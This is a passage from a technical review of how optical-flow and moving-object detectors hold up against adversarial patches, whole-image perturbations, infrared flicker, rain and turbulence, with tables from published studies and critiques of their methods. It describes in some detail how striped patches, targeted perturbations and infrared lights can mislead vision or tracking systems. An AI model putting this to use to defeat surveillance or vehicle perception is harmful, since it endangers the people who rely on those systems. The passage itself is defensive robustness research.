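Depth measurements from another sensor would resolve both ambiguities. A longer clip can also separate the car from the lamp post if the camera stops during it, because the post then stops moving in the image while the car does not. Stopping doesn't help distinguish the sticker from the houses, because both then have zero flow.

### What would tell the car from the sticker?

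A detector can use motion to separate things that move differently, but it needs a further assumption to separate real things from deceptive ones, for example to accept a car and reject an adversarial sticker.

A vision system could treat zero optical flow as suspicious while the camera is moving. This rule would flag dirt on the lens and captions, but also the bonnet of the vehicle carrying the camera and another car driving alongside at the same speed. An attacker who can edit the video could also avoid the rule by making an adversarial mark drift slowly.

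A stricter assumption is that real objects occupy a consistent place in space. The car grows in the image as it approaches, and a lamp post can pass in front of it, but nothing in the scene can pass in front of a sticker on the lens. Checking this requires depth information and several frames, and it makes a mark pasted into the video harder to disguise. However, an adversarial patch on the car's door passes every such check because the door really is where it appears to be.

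The detector could instead use appearance and allow recognised objects, such as cars, to move independently. RoDynRF similarly uses a fixed list of object classes to clean up its masks, and *RoDyGS* reports failures when something outside the list moves. A defence built this way would also rely on a recognition model, which the attacker may be able to fool.

For a fixed camera, the operator can record which marks were present at installation and investigate any new mark with zero flow. This may be the most practical of the four assumptions, but it works because the operator has a trusted record, and motion only helps to find the mark.

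None of these assumptions makes it possible to detect the pattern on the wall. The true flow of a surface point depends on its position, its movement and the camera's movement, but not on its colour. Replacing a harmless poster with an adversarial one of the same size leaves the true flow unchanged, so any detector that uses only the true flow must produce the same output for both. The same is true of a patch on a T-shirt or a vehicle, because the patch moves with the surface it is on.

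Motion can still reveal that a picture is flat. Suppose the poster shows a life-sized person who appears to be standing 5 m away, in front of the wall. A real person there would shift by 8 pixels, but the poster shifts by 4, the same as the wall. To use this clue, the detector must recognise a person and estimate the distance, and it would also flag an ordinary advertisement. The clue does not work for an abstract pattern, which gives the detector no basis for expecting a different shift.

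### Learning the separation

Recent methods train a network to separate scene motion from camera motion, without fitting a geometric model to each pair of frames. *Moving Regions, Not Moving Objects* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a pixel in a source frame as moving if the scene point it shows moves independently of the camera between that frame and a target frame. If a person stands still and then raises an arm, the correct mask is first empty and then covers only the arm. Many datasets instead label the whole person as moving throughout the video, so a network can score well by recognising people without measuring motion.

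The network MoRSe (Moving-Region Segmentation) segments moving regions without computing optical flow. An encoder pre-trained on 3D reconstruction converts both frames into features. For each position in the source frame, the network compares the features there with those of the target frame in four rounds and outputs a motion score. During training, the encoder also predicts the camera's position and direction, but the network does not use these predictions to compute the mask.

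Jin and colleagues built MoRSe-5K, a benchmark of 42 sequences, half of them computer-generated. In one part, only the camera moves, so any pixel marked as moving is an error. The table below gives the false alarms on that part, where a false alarm is a frame with more than 20 such pixels. The last column averages the overlap and boundary scores on the other sequences, where a perfect mask would score 100.

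| Method | Pixels wrongly marked | Frames with a false alarm | Accuracy on moving regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowSAM (flow and a general segmentation model) | 32.26% | 100% | 16.04 |
| RoMo (epipolar test and a classifier) | 4.22% | 27.67% | 48.03 |
| GMOS-S (learned, marks whole objects) | 0.60% | 6.82% | 69.64 |
| MoRSe | 0.0009% | 0.75% | 77.98 |

The frame-level false-alarm rate for MoRSe is from a single run, and the average over repeated runs was 1.45%. Without the camera-prediction task, the rate rose to 5.47%, so learning about camera motion helps even though the network never subtracts that motion.

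The comparison favours MoRSe to some extent, because the benchmark defines motion the same way as MoRSe's training data. GMOS, a related method, came first on three older benchmarks that label whole objects. MoRSe can also miss very small movements, and it fills in blank walls and tiled floors unevenly. Over 92% of its training samples came from mostly synthetic scenes, and Jin and colleagues say its transfer to real footage is untested at scale.

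In the street example, their definition marks the car but not the printed pattern, so even a perfect version of MoRSe would not detect the pattern. The definition doesn't settle how to treat the sticker, which is not part of the scene the camera is filming.

Knobel, Zisserman and Asano (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos*, keep the idea of compensating for one motion and then examining the rest, but apply it to features. Their Structured Dynamics Model uses a fixed, pre-trained image network to turn neighbouring frames into features $f_{t-1}$ and $f_t$, and then predicts the second from the first in two stages:

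$$f_{t-1} \;\xrightarrow{\;p_t\;}\; f_t^{(1)} \;\xrightarrow{\;r_t\;}\; f_t^{(2)} \approx f_t.$$

The primary token $p_t$ is a list of 768 numbers that summarises the main change between the frames. The residual token $r_t$, also 768 numbers, summarises what the first stage did not capture. In one clip, the first stage corrected the edges of a track as the camera moved but increased the error around a moving car, which the second stage then reduced.

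Most of the training videos have no motion labels. Some synthetic clips are labeled as having a static scene or a static camera. If the scene is static, the first stage has to make the prediction alone. If the camera is static, a penalty discourages the first stage from changing anything.

To find out what each token contains, Knobel and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the true motion from it. They standardised the motion values, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. On synthetic videos with moving cameras, the error for camera motion was 0.16 from the primary token and 0.28 from the residual token. For object motion, it was 0.21 from the primary token and 0.19 from the residual token, so the separation is far from complete.

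On real YouTube clips with a nearly static camera, the primary token predicted object motion better, with an error of 0.71 compared with 0.79, despite the penalty during training. The primary token follows the dominant change, whatever causes it, just as a robust fit follows a bus that fills the frame. A defender should therefore not treat it as a measure of camera motion. VGGT, a larger network trained on 3D data, estimated camera motion much more accurately on the synthetic videos, with an error of 0.03.

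### Rain, noise and turbulent air

Bad weather and poor image quality can disrupt the separation even without an attacker. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tested nine flow networks on 2,000 computer-generated frames with 20 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, compression and weather. Sixteen of the corruptions are consistent over time, between the two cameras of a stereo pair, or with scene depth. For example, raindrops and snowflakes follow 3D paths from one frame to the next, while sensor noise differs in every image.

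Their main measure is the end-point error between the flow $f(I)$ on the clean frames and the flow $f(I^c)$ on the corrupted ones:

$$R^c_{\text{EPE}} = \text{EPE}\big[f(I),\,f(I^c)\big].$$

This requires no true flow, but it measures stability, not accuracy. A network that always returned zero flow would have a perfect score of 0, and one that correctly reported the motion of a snowflake would have a worse score for doing so. The results for five of the networks, in pixels, are:

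| Network | Error on clean frames | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Rain | Snow | Average of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.49 | 16.73 | 8.54 | 2.96 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.70 | 8.60 | 3.60 | 2.98 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 0.92 | 7.43 | 42.41 | 7.16 | 5.64 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 63.71 | 39.79 | 7.01 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 1.04 | 2.79 | 40.18 | 39.73 | 7.25 |

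The average can be misleading for a particular use. FlowNet2 was the most stable of the nine under noise and the least stable in rain, so it might suit a dim indoor camera but not one on a car. SEA-RAFT's lead also calls for some caution, because Oei and colleagues write that none of the networks was fine-tuned on Spring, the dataset they corrupted, but they list the SEA-RAFT weights as a "Spring" version.

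Oei and colleagues brightened every frame by the same amount, so a surface point still has nearly the same brightness in neighbouring frames. The brightness column therefore provides little information about flicker.

Rain has the largest effect, and most of the resulting error is outside the drops. Oei and colleagues recalculated the scores without the pixels that the rain had altered, which made up about 90% of the image, and the scores changed by at most 5%. The networks had spread the false motion into the background around the drops. More accurate networks tended to keep these errors closer to the drops.

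A robust fit might still cope with some of this. In rain, RAFT's flow changed by more than 1 pixel at 39% of pixels, so most pixels would still give roughly the right camera motion. But after subtraction, that 39% could contain false motion, and the average change of 42 pixels is much larger than the 5 pixels of motion left for the car in the street example. In snow, PWC-Net's flow changed by more than 1 pixel at 91% of pixels, so any method would have little stable background to fit.

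These tests use synthetic corruptions. As a check on real video, Oei and colleagues compared the networks' errors on the noisiest 10% of frames in the KITTI driving dataset with their errors on the other frames. Networks that were relatively stable under synthetic noise were mostly stable on the noisy driving frames too, except for FlowFormer. Oei and colleagues did not run a similar check for rain or snow.

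Turbulent air makes the background appear to move. Over long distances, the air bends light by amounts that vary across the image and from moment to moment, so a static building seems to ripple. Compensating for camera motion doesn't remove these ripples, because no single camera movement could produce them.

*Turbulence-Robust Dynamic Object Segmentation with Multi-Signal Priors and SAM2 Refinement* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines optical flow with other evidence. The method uses RAFT to estimate flow between neighbouring frames and between frames further apart, where a slow object has moved a measurable distance. A general image network, DINOv2, favours regions that look like objects, and a background model flags pixels that differ from their earlier values. A weighted sum of these signals produces candidate boxes, and a segmentation model, SAM2, traces the object in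 each box.

The system scored 0.425 on intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover. The score was lowest, at 0.333, for a bird flying behind a pillar. Peng and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by looking at intermediate results, and they give scores only for the complete system. Readers therefore cannot tell how much each signal contributed or how well the same settings would work on new scenes.

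They also discard any box that overlaps little with the boxes in both the previous and the next frame, assuming that real objects, unlike ripples, persist across frames. This rule can remove real objects that appear only briefly, so they added a step that restores missing detections of the bird from nearby frames. A motion check with the same filter would discard a single-frame perturbation as turbulence, because it is as brief as a ripple.

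## Choosing a motion estimator that withstands patches

A motion check can only be as reliable as the optical flow it starts from, and a patch in the scene can corrupt that flow much more in some networks than in others. On driving images from KITTI, a patch 102 pixels wide raised one network's error by 41 pixels and another's by less than 3. Researchers have offered two explanations for the difference, which lead to different advice about which network to use.

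### The first patch attacks

Ranjan and colleagues attacked five networks of two designs. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoders, in which an encoder condenses the frames into increasingly coarse grids of features and a decoder expands these into a full-size flow field. SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future use a spatial pyramid, estimating the flow on a small copy of the frames first and then correcting it on larger copies.

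Because KITTI has so few frames with true flow, Ranjan and colleagues treated each network's own prediction on clean frames as correct while optimising the patch, which an attacker can do with any unlabelled video. They varied the patch's size by up to 5% and its rotation by up to 10 degrees, then placed the finished patch at a random position in each test image. The table shows the resulting EPE in pixels, with the patch's share of the image in brackets:

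| Network | Design | No patch | 25 pixels (0.1%) | 51 pixels (0.5%) | 102 pixels (2.1%) | 153 pixels (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | Encoder-decoder | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | Pyramid | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | Pyramid | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
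| Back2Future | Pyramid | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

The smallest patch doubled FlowNetC's error, and most of the added error must lie outside the patch. If it were all under the patch, the extra error there would have to be roughly 11,000 pixels, but the image is only 1,280 pixels wide.

They also optimised one patch against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and moved it with the static scene. This patch raised FlowNetC's error to 86.12, although they had not used FlowNetC to make it. The error was still 80.69 when they excluded the patch area. FlowNet2 contains a copy of FlowNetC, which probably explains why the patch transferred so well.

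The same patch barely affected two classical methods. It changed the error of EpicFlow, which fills in a flow field from a sparse set of matches, from 4.52 to 4.66, and that of LDOF, which works from image derivatives, from 9.20 to 9.17. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that classical methods are robust, but they never optimised a patch against either method. The result shows only that a patch made for neural networks does not transfer to these two.

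Finally, they printed the patch and filmed it in a real scene. FlowNetC's flow estimates failed over a large area and recovered when a person stepped in front of the patch. The attack worked on FlowNetC whether or not the camera moved, and on FlowNet2 it worked better when the camera moved. They showed these results on video but did not measure the error, so the test shows that a printed patch can work but not how often it does.

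### Is the encoder-decoder to blame?

To find the cause, Ranjan and colleagues pasted the patch onto an image of random noise and gave the network two identical copies. Nothing moves between identical frames, so any flow in the output is an error, and any strong response inside the network shows where the error arises.

In FlowNetC, the response to the patch spread over the whole image by the end of the encoder, and the decoder amplified it. PWC-Net predicted large false motions at the coarse levels of its pyramid, with or without the patch, but corrected them at the finer levels. Ranjan and colleagues therefore blamed the encoder-decoder design and recommended classical ideas such as image pyramids and correlations.

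Schrodi and colleagues found two problems with this account. The first was that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the images incorrectly. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 were trained on brightness values between 0 and 1, with the average colour subtracted, but the attack code supplied values between $-1$ and 1, which doubled the contrast relative to the training images.

FlowNetC was still vulnerable with the correct scaling, where a 102-pixel patch raised its error to 52.66, compared with 94.51 under the wrong scaling. FlowNet2's error rose from 10.07 to 12.40, compared with a rise from 11.82 to 27.59 under the wrong scaling. The optimised patch now increased the error of FlowNet2, an encoder-decoder, less than it increased the error of PWC-Net, a pyramid network.

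The second problem was a counterexample, FlowNetS, which is an encoder-decoder like FlowNetC but has no correlation layer. Its error rose only from 14.33 to 17.35. Schrodi and colleagues accept that a decoder can amplify an error, but conclude that the error must start somewhere else.

### Repeated patterns in the correlation layer

Schrodi and colleagues compared FlowNetC's internal features with and without the attack. The two sets were similar before the correlation layer, at a distance of 0.246 on a standard statistical measure, but the distance rose to 3.331 after it. In PWC-Net and RAFT, which also have correlation layers, the two sets stayed similar throughout.

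To test whether the correlation layer was responsible, the researchers pasted a patch of random noise into the images and stored the features it produced in each part of FlowNetC. They then put the adversarial patch in the same place, which gave an average error of 25.95. Replacing the correlation layer's output with the stored features reduced the error to 12.67, and replacing its input instead reduced it to 11.31. Replacing the features on the path that bypasses the correlation layer did not reduce the error, which was 28.36.

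They argue that repetition within the patch makes the layer's matches ambiguous. Suppose a stationary patch has vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, and the layer compares displacements of up to 20 pixels in each direction. In the middle of the patch, horizontal shifts of $-16$, $-8$, 0, 8 and 16 pixels all match perfectly. Vertical shifts don't change the stripes, so each of these horizontal shifts matches at all 41 vertical displacements, giving 205 perfect matches, only one of which is correct. This is a severe form of the aperture problem. The later layers then spread the ambiguous scores into the surrounding area.

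The edge of the patch would identify the correct match, because it matches in only one place. The network can use the edge only where the receptive field before the correlation layer reaches it. In FlowNetC this field is 31 by 31 pixels, so near the centre of a 102-pixel patch it contains only the pattern. The fields are 106 pixels wide in RAFT and 631 in PWC-Net, so each feature in those networks also depends on pixels outside the patch.

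If repetition is the cause, an attacker should not need to optimise anything. Schrodi and colleagues hand-drew a round patch with black and white vertical stripes and tried it at a grid of positions in each image. The table gives the EPE with a 102-pixel patch. "Worst" is the error at the most damaging position in each image, averaged over the images.

| Network | No patch | Optimised patch, worst | Stripes, median | Stripes, worst |
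|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 23.28 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 9.95 | 12.16 | 9.60 | 13.08 |

The stripes did nearly as much damage to FlowNetC as the optimised patch did. Wider stripes had less effect, which fits the explanation, since a longer period leaves fewer matching shifts.

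The hand-drawn stripes did more damage to FlowNet2, FlowNetS and RAFT than the patch that Schrodi and colleagues had optimised, so the optimiser had evidently not found the most harmful pattern. FlowNet2 looks safe in the second column, but the last column shows that it isn't. Anyone testing a network should therefore treat the result of an optimised attack as a lower limit on the possible damage.

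### Enlarging the receptive field, and the reverse test

Robust FlowNetC, in the last row of the table, is FlowNetC with a modified encoder. Schrodi and colleagues replaced the single layer at each resolution with four layers of smaller filters, which widened the receptive field from 31 to 103 pixels. The worst-case error with the stripes fell from 46.12 to 13.08. The stripes are a useful test because they are drawn by hand, without gradients, and a network can seem robust merely because its gradients mislead the optimiser.

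They also adopted RAFT's training procedure, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of the receptive field. A series of variants with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels provides better evidence. Error under attack generally fell as the field grew, although the two variants with larger filters had higher error than this trend would predict.

A designer can widen the receptive field by adding layers or by dilation, which spaces out the pixels that each filter reads and takes less computation. With the widest spacing, an optimised patch had barely more effect than random noise (a worst-case error of 23.4 against 23.32), but the error on clean images rose to 18.81. Adding layers instead reduced the clean error from 11.50 to 9.95, though the new training accounted for some of that reduction.

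If a small receptive field causes the weakness, it should be possible to make a robust network vulnerable by shrinking it. Schrodi and colleagues tried this on RAFT. They replaced its encoder with FlowNetC's, removed the separate context encoder, and trained the result as before. They also made each change separately. These are the errors with the 102-pixel striped patch:

| Encoder before the correlation layer | Context encoder | No patch | Stripes, median | Stripes, worst |
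|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT's own | Yes | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| RAFT's own | No | 6.88 | 6.43 | 10.09 |
| FlowNetC's | Yes | 5.84 | 5.78 | 10.50 |
| FlowNetC's | No | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 |

Together, the two changes more than doubled the worst-case error, even with RAFT's iterative refinement still in place. This supports the explanation but also qualifies it. With both FlowNetC's encoder and the context encoder, the worst-case error was only 10.50, so a small receptive field before the correlation layer need not cause large errors if the network has another source of information about the surroundings. Even the weakest version was far less vulnerable than FlowNetC, and the patch barely affected it at most positions.

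The evidence favours Schrodi and colleagues' explanation over the encoder-decoder one. They predicted which change would repair a weak network and which would damage a strong one, and both predictions held. Their advice is also more specific, as they recommend a network whose features depend on an area wider than the patches likely to appear in its input.

That condition has a limit, because a patch takes up more of the image as the camera approaches it. The largest patch tested was 153 pixels wide, and it raised Robust FlowNetC's worst-case error only slightly, to 13.64. But in a round patch of that size, only features within about 5 pixels of the centre depend on the pattern alone. The test therefore provides little evidence about a patch that fills half the frame.

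### What a robust network leaves unsolved

The striped patch lowered RAFT's measured error at most positions, from 5.86 to a median of 5.49. Schrodi and colleagues pasted the patch at the same place in both frames and set the true flow under it to zero. RAFT correctly predicts zero flow there, so the patch replaces pixels that may have been difficult with easy ones. A low average error under attack can therefore partly reflect how the test scores the patch area.

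At the worst patch positions, PWC-Net and RAFT can also fail badly, especially where the image contains large motion, such as a fast-moving object. Schrodi and colleagues think an attacker would find this hard to exploit, since the patch must be in the right position in the right frame. This is reasonable for a single frame, but a camera on a vehicle records thousands. As traffic passes behind a patch on the windscreen, a fast car may eventually reach a position where the patch causes a large error. Errors in those frames also matter most for a system that tracks vehicles.

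Some of this error is unrelated to the attack, because any sticker hides part of the scene and a network cannot match an object that is hidden. The comparison with random noise separates the effect of the attack from that of the occlusion, but Schrodi and colleagues report it only for FlowNetC with dilated filters, so it is unclear how much of RAFT's rise from 5.86 to 8.69 an ordinary sticker would also have caused.

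Moving the patch increases the error only slightly. Schrodi and colleagues let the patch shift by up to 50 pixels and rotate freely between frames. Robust FlowNetC estimated the shift correctly, even when the patch moved against its surroundings, but made small errors when the patch rotated. When they moved an optimised patch with the static scene, the worst-case error rose from 12.16 to 13.60. They attribute the increase to patches near the border that had left the image by the second frame.

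A designer can check most of this before choosing a network. The test needs the same image scaling as the network's training, footage from the intended camera, and two patches of equal size, one striped and one of random noise. Comparing the two patches at many positions, in the worst frames as well as on average, shows how much the stripes add to the effect of an ordinary obstruction. The test covers only patches, and a large receptive field does not stop faint noise from steering the flow when an attacker can alter the whole video stream.

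### Networks newer than RAFT

As part of a study of patch-removal defences, *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) extended the patch tests to two newer networks, GMA and FlowFormer. GMA adds a step to RAFT that shares motion information across the image, and FlowFormer uses a transformer. For each network, they optimised 100-pixel patches with several settings and kept the most damaging setting. They mainly measured the average change in flow outside the patch, in pixels, which avoids having to decide the correct flow under the patch.

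| Network, without a defence | Change outside the patch | EPE without patch | EPE with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 15.42 | 84.48 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 13.26 | 15.27 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 11.10 | 12.64 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 24.03 | 25.11 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer correctly estimated the patch as a motionless object and kept the flow around it largely intact. GMA and FlowFormer were slightly less stable than the older RAFT, so newer designs are not necessarily more robust. FlowFormer's measured robustness may also be too high, because Scheurer and colleagues optimised the patches used against it for 1,000 steps instead of 2,500 and tried fewer settings due to the network's size.

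RAFT's clean error is 0.63 in the tests by Scheurer and colleagues, who probably used weights fine-tuned on KITTI, but 5.86 in those by Schrodi and colleagues, whose weights were not fine-tuned on it. The figures are therefore comparable within each study but not between them, and the 0.33 may overstate RAFT's stability on footage unlike its training data.

One result from Scheurer and colleagues also complicates the explanation based on repetition. They made a checkerboard patch by hand to trigger the defences, but without a defence, it changed FlowNetC's flow outside the patch by only 1.19 pixels. A checkerboard repeats as regularly as stripes do, so a repeating pattern is evidently not enough without the right scale or shape. The squares may have been too fine for the encoder to preserve, but the researchers did not investigate this.

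There seem to be no published patch tests for the most recent estimators, such as SEA-RAFT, WAFT and MegaFlow, all cited in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (2026). Oei and colleagues tested SEA-RAFT under rain and noise, but those tests did not use a patch designed to mislead it. Because SEA-RAFT is based on RAFT, there is reason to expect it to behave similarly, but the experiment with RAFT's encoder shows how much changing components can matter.

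Accuracy is no substitute for such a test either. *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 57 sets of trained weights under nine adversarial attacks and 23 kinds of image corruption, and found that the methods with the best scores on standard benchmarks were not reliable. This result concerns attacks in general. Patches may follow a different pattern, since the most accurate networks in the table above were also the most stable.

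### Infrared light on a moving object

A large receptive field resolves ambiguous matches, but it does not restore brightness constancy. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that violates brightness constancy by attaching infrared lights to an object and changing their brightness from frame to frame. Many cameras record infrared light, but people do not see it. The attack is meant to make the object's motion disappear from the estimated flow or become unrecognisable.

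Physical lights provide no gradients, so You et al. tried different settings on the real equipment and kept those that disturbed the flow most. Because this search is too slow for a moving target, they trained a small network on the results to choose each setting from the previous one.

They tested the attack on RAFT and PWC-Net and report success at different speeds, distances and light levels. Their main score is meant to approach 1 as the flow becomes blank. For RAFT with 15 refinement steps, the score rose from 0.814 without the attack to 0.912 with it. Taken at face value, this means the attack removed about half of the visible motion.

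The score is hard to interpret, however. RAFT with only 5 refinement steps scored 0.900 without any attack, because it had not yet estimated the motion well. The paper's formula also appears to give higher scores for more flow, the opposite of the score's stated meaning, unless You and colleagues applied it to a colour picture in which white means no motion. They do not report EPE and did not test whether a tracker would lose the object.

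Their comparisons have other gaps. They give unattacked scores only for the experiment on refinement steps. In the speed test, RAFT's score under attack fell from 0.929 at 6 cm per second to 0.838 at 33 cm per second, but without an unattacked score at each speed, we can't tell how much the attack contributed. They also did not compare the attack with randomly flashing lights, although Pony and colleagues had found that random flicker alone can mislead a video classifier. One reported score is 1.869, probably a misprint for 0.869, since the score cannot exceed 1.

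The object was a plastic plate on a track, between 30 and 120 cm from the camera. You and colleagues suggest that a driver or a thief could use the method to avoid being tracked, but a car on a road is much larger, faster and farther away. The experiment makes it plausible that changing light can disturb RAFT and PWC-Net at close range, but does not establish how large the disturbance is or whether it would defeat a working surveillance system.

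An infrared-blocking filter would stop this attack before it reached the network, whichever estimator the system used. The filter is practical for a daytime camera but not for one that relies on infrared lamps at night.

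## Measuring the estimator under whole-image perturbations

A patch changes a few pixels by a lot, so an estimator can sometimes use the rest of the image to correct the error. If an attacker changes every pixel slightly, the estimator has no clean region to use, and a wide receptive field only takes in more altered pixels. An estimator that passes a patch test therefore also needs to be tested on small whole-image perturbations.

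### The perturbation-constrained attack

A fair comparison gives every estimator the same limit on the perturbation and looks for the most damaging change within it. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, designed an attack for this purpose, known as PCFA. It alters both frames to push the estimated flow towards a target that the tester chooses. Let $f$ be the flow the network estimates from the clean frames, $f'$ its estimate from the altered frames, and $f^*$ the target. The attack solves

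$$\min_{\delta}\;\text{EPE}(f',\,f^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i^2}\;\le\;\epsilon_2,$$

where $N$ counts all the colour values in the two frames. Most of the experiments use $\epsilon_2=0.005$, so a typical value changes by 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. PGD usually limits each value separately, but PCFA limits only the average. It could spend the whole allowance on 1% of the values and change those by 5% of the range.

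PCFA adds a penalty to the loss when the perturbation exceeds the limit, then runs 20 steps of an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The usual target is zero flow, which would make a moving scene appear still. On KITTI, the attack reduced the average length of RAFT's flow from 32.37 pixels to 3.54. The cosine loss from the first patch attacks had no effect with this target because a vector of length zero has no direction.

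Schmalfuss and colleagues score attack strength and adversarial robustness separately. Attack strength is $\text{EPE}(f',f^*)$, the remaining distance to the target, so a low value means a strong attack. Adversarial robustness is $\text{EPE}(f',f)$, the change in the network's output, so a low value means a robust network. Oei and colleagues used this same measure of stability for natural corruptions. It does not measure accuracy, so a robust network can still be inaccurate.

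Suppose a network estimates a movement of 4 pixels to the right and the attack's target is zero. An attack that produces 0 reaches the target, which gives it a strength score of 0, and changes the output by 4. An attack that produces 12 changes the output by 8 but misses the target by 12. Schmalfuss and colleagues got the second kind of result when they tried to reverse RAFT's flow using the cosine loss. The output changed by 81.35 pixels but ended up 129.44 pixels from the target, about twice as far as it had started.

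### Were the accurate estimators robust?

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared five networks on KITTI and Sintel and found that the ranking by robustness was roughly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. RAFT and GMA were the most accurate and the least robust, SpyNet was the opposite, and FlowNet2 and PWC-Net were in the middle.

SpyNet is more robust than RAFT, but the zero-flow target exaggerates the gap when it is measured in pixels. An attack that fully succeeds changes the output by exactly the motion the network had originally estimated, so the output can change less when that estimate is smaller. The paper does not give SpyNet's original estimate, but its other results imply only about 12 to 17 pixels of motion on KITTI. The attack left 4.54 pixels, so it removed roughly two-thirds of SpyNet's estimated motion, compared with 88% of RAFT's in the same experiment.

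Schmalfuss and colleagues interpret the ranking as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Five networks are too few to establish one, especially since the two at the bottom, RAFT and GMA, share most of their design. But the ranking does show that a defender cannot assume that an accurate estimator will withstand noise.

### Making a network output a chosen flow

Schrodi and colleagues instead limited the change in each pixel value to $\epsilon=0.02$ of the range, or about 5 levels. Using the network's weights and both frames, they took repeated gradient steps to move the estimated flow towards a target they chose. One target was the flow from a different driving scene. Another was a flow field in the shape of the number 42, which no real street scene could produce, and the attack needed 100 steps to reach it.

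On ten pairs of KITTI frames, the attack moved the flow estimated by PWC-Net, RAFT and Robust FlowNetC closer to the target than to the true flow, even at $\epsilon=0.002$, which is half a brightness level. The changes that protected FlowNetC against patches therefore did not protect it here. Ten pairs are a small sample, and success with two kinds of target doesn't prove that an attacker can produce any flow. Targets copied from a real drive are the more worrying kind for a defender, because the false flow would look plausible in any check that examines only the flow.

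Universal perturbations were much weaker. Schrodi and colleagues optimised one perturbation for many frame pairs and found no severe loss of accuracy at small limits such as 0.02. The worst cases were frames with dark, uniform areas such as shadows, or with large camera movements.

### Why the exact frames matter

A small perturbation works by adding up many tiny effects. Suppose a frame has 10,000 brightness values, and changing any one of them by one level moves the estimated flow by 0.001 pixels one way or the other. An attacker who knows whether to raise or lower each value can move the flow by 10 pixels. If each value is raised or lowered at random, most of the effects cancel and the flow typically moves by about 0.1 pixels.

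Which directions of noise work depends on the frames. To change a match between two frames, the noise has to weaken the correct match and strengthen a wrong one where the texture is. When the camera moves, the texture shifts and the noise no longer fits it. Schrodi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perturbations against stereo networks, which match a left image to a right one, lost much of their effect by the next moment in the video.

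Shadows are an exception because they have little texture, so a faint pattern can become the strongest texture there even if the attacker does not know what the frame contains. If the pattern is the same in both frames, it matches itself at zero displacement, which gives the network evidence that nothing has moved.

Schrodi and colleagues conclude that flow networks are robust as long as the attacker has no access to the image stream. The PCFA experiments provide a test of this claim. Schmalfuss and colleagues computed one pattern from training frames, added it to both frames of every test pair, and measured how far the flow changed. They also applied each pattern to networks it was not made for. These are the changes in RAFT's flow, in pixels, with an average perturbation of 0.5% of the range:

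| Network used to make the pattern | KITTI | Sintel |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 3.52 | 8.44 |
| GMA | 3.19 | 8.18 |
| FlowNet2 | 2.88 | 7.78 |
| PWC-Net | 2.52 | 6.86 |
| SpyNet | 1.87 | 6.79 |

The attacker in these tests had not seen the frames, and in all but the first row did not have RAFT's weights either. On KITTI the changes are small compared with RAFT's average flow of 32.37 pixels, and far from the near-total erasure the attack achieves with the exact frames. But in the street example, the car had only 5 pixels of motion left after camera-motion compensation, so an error of 3 pixels would matter. The paper gives no figures for random noise of the same size, so some of the effect may come from RAFT's general sensitivity to noise.

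The two studies also measure different things. Schrodi and colleagues compare the estimated flow with the true flow, while Schmalfuss and colleagues compare it with the network's output before the attack. If the true movement is 10 pixels and an attack changes the estimate from 7 to 13, the error stays at 3 pixels even though the output has changed by 6. The average error can therefore barely rise even when an attack changes the output substantially.

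"Access to the image stream" can mean reading the frames or altering them. The results support the claim that an attacker must read the frames to dictate the flow, since nobody has shown this can be done without the exact frames. They don't support it for smaller errors, which need only a fixed pattern added to every frame. A film on the lens could in principle add one, since it would stay in the same place in both frames, but the lens would blur a pattern that close, and Schmalfuss and colleagues tested only digital versions. The attacker can also change the scene itself, as You and colleagues did with infrared lights tuned partly to maximise the brightness difference between consecutive frames.

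For a stored video, the distinction hardly helps the defender, because whoever uploads the file has every frame and unlimited time. With a live camera, the attacker has to read each frame, compute the noise and insert it before the frame reaches the network.

### Snow placed in three dimensions

Noise added to the pixels ignores the geometry of the scene. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, built an attack from simulated snow, rain, sparks and fog that respects it. Each snowflake has a position $q$ in space, measured from the first camera position, and falls by $m$ before the next frame. It appears in the two images at

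$$p_1 = P(q), \qquad p_2 = P(Tq + m),$$

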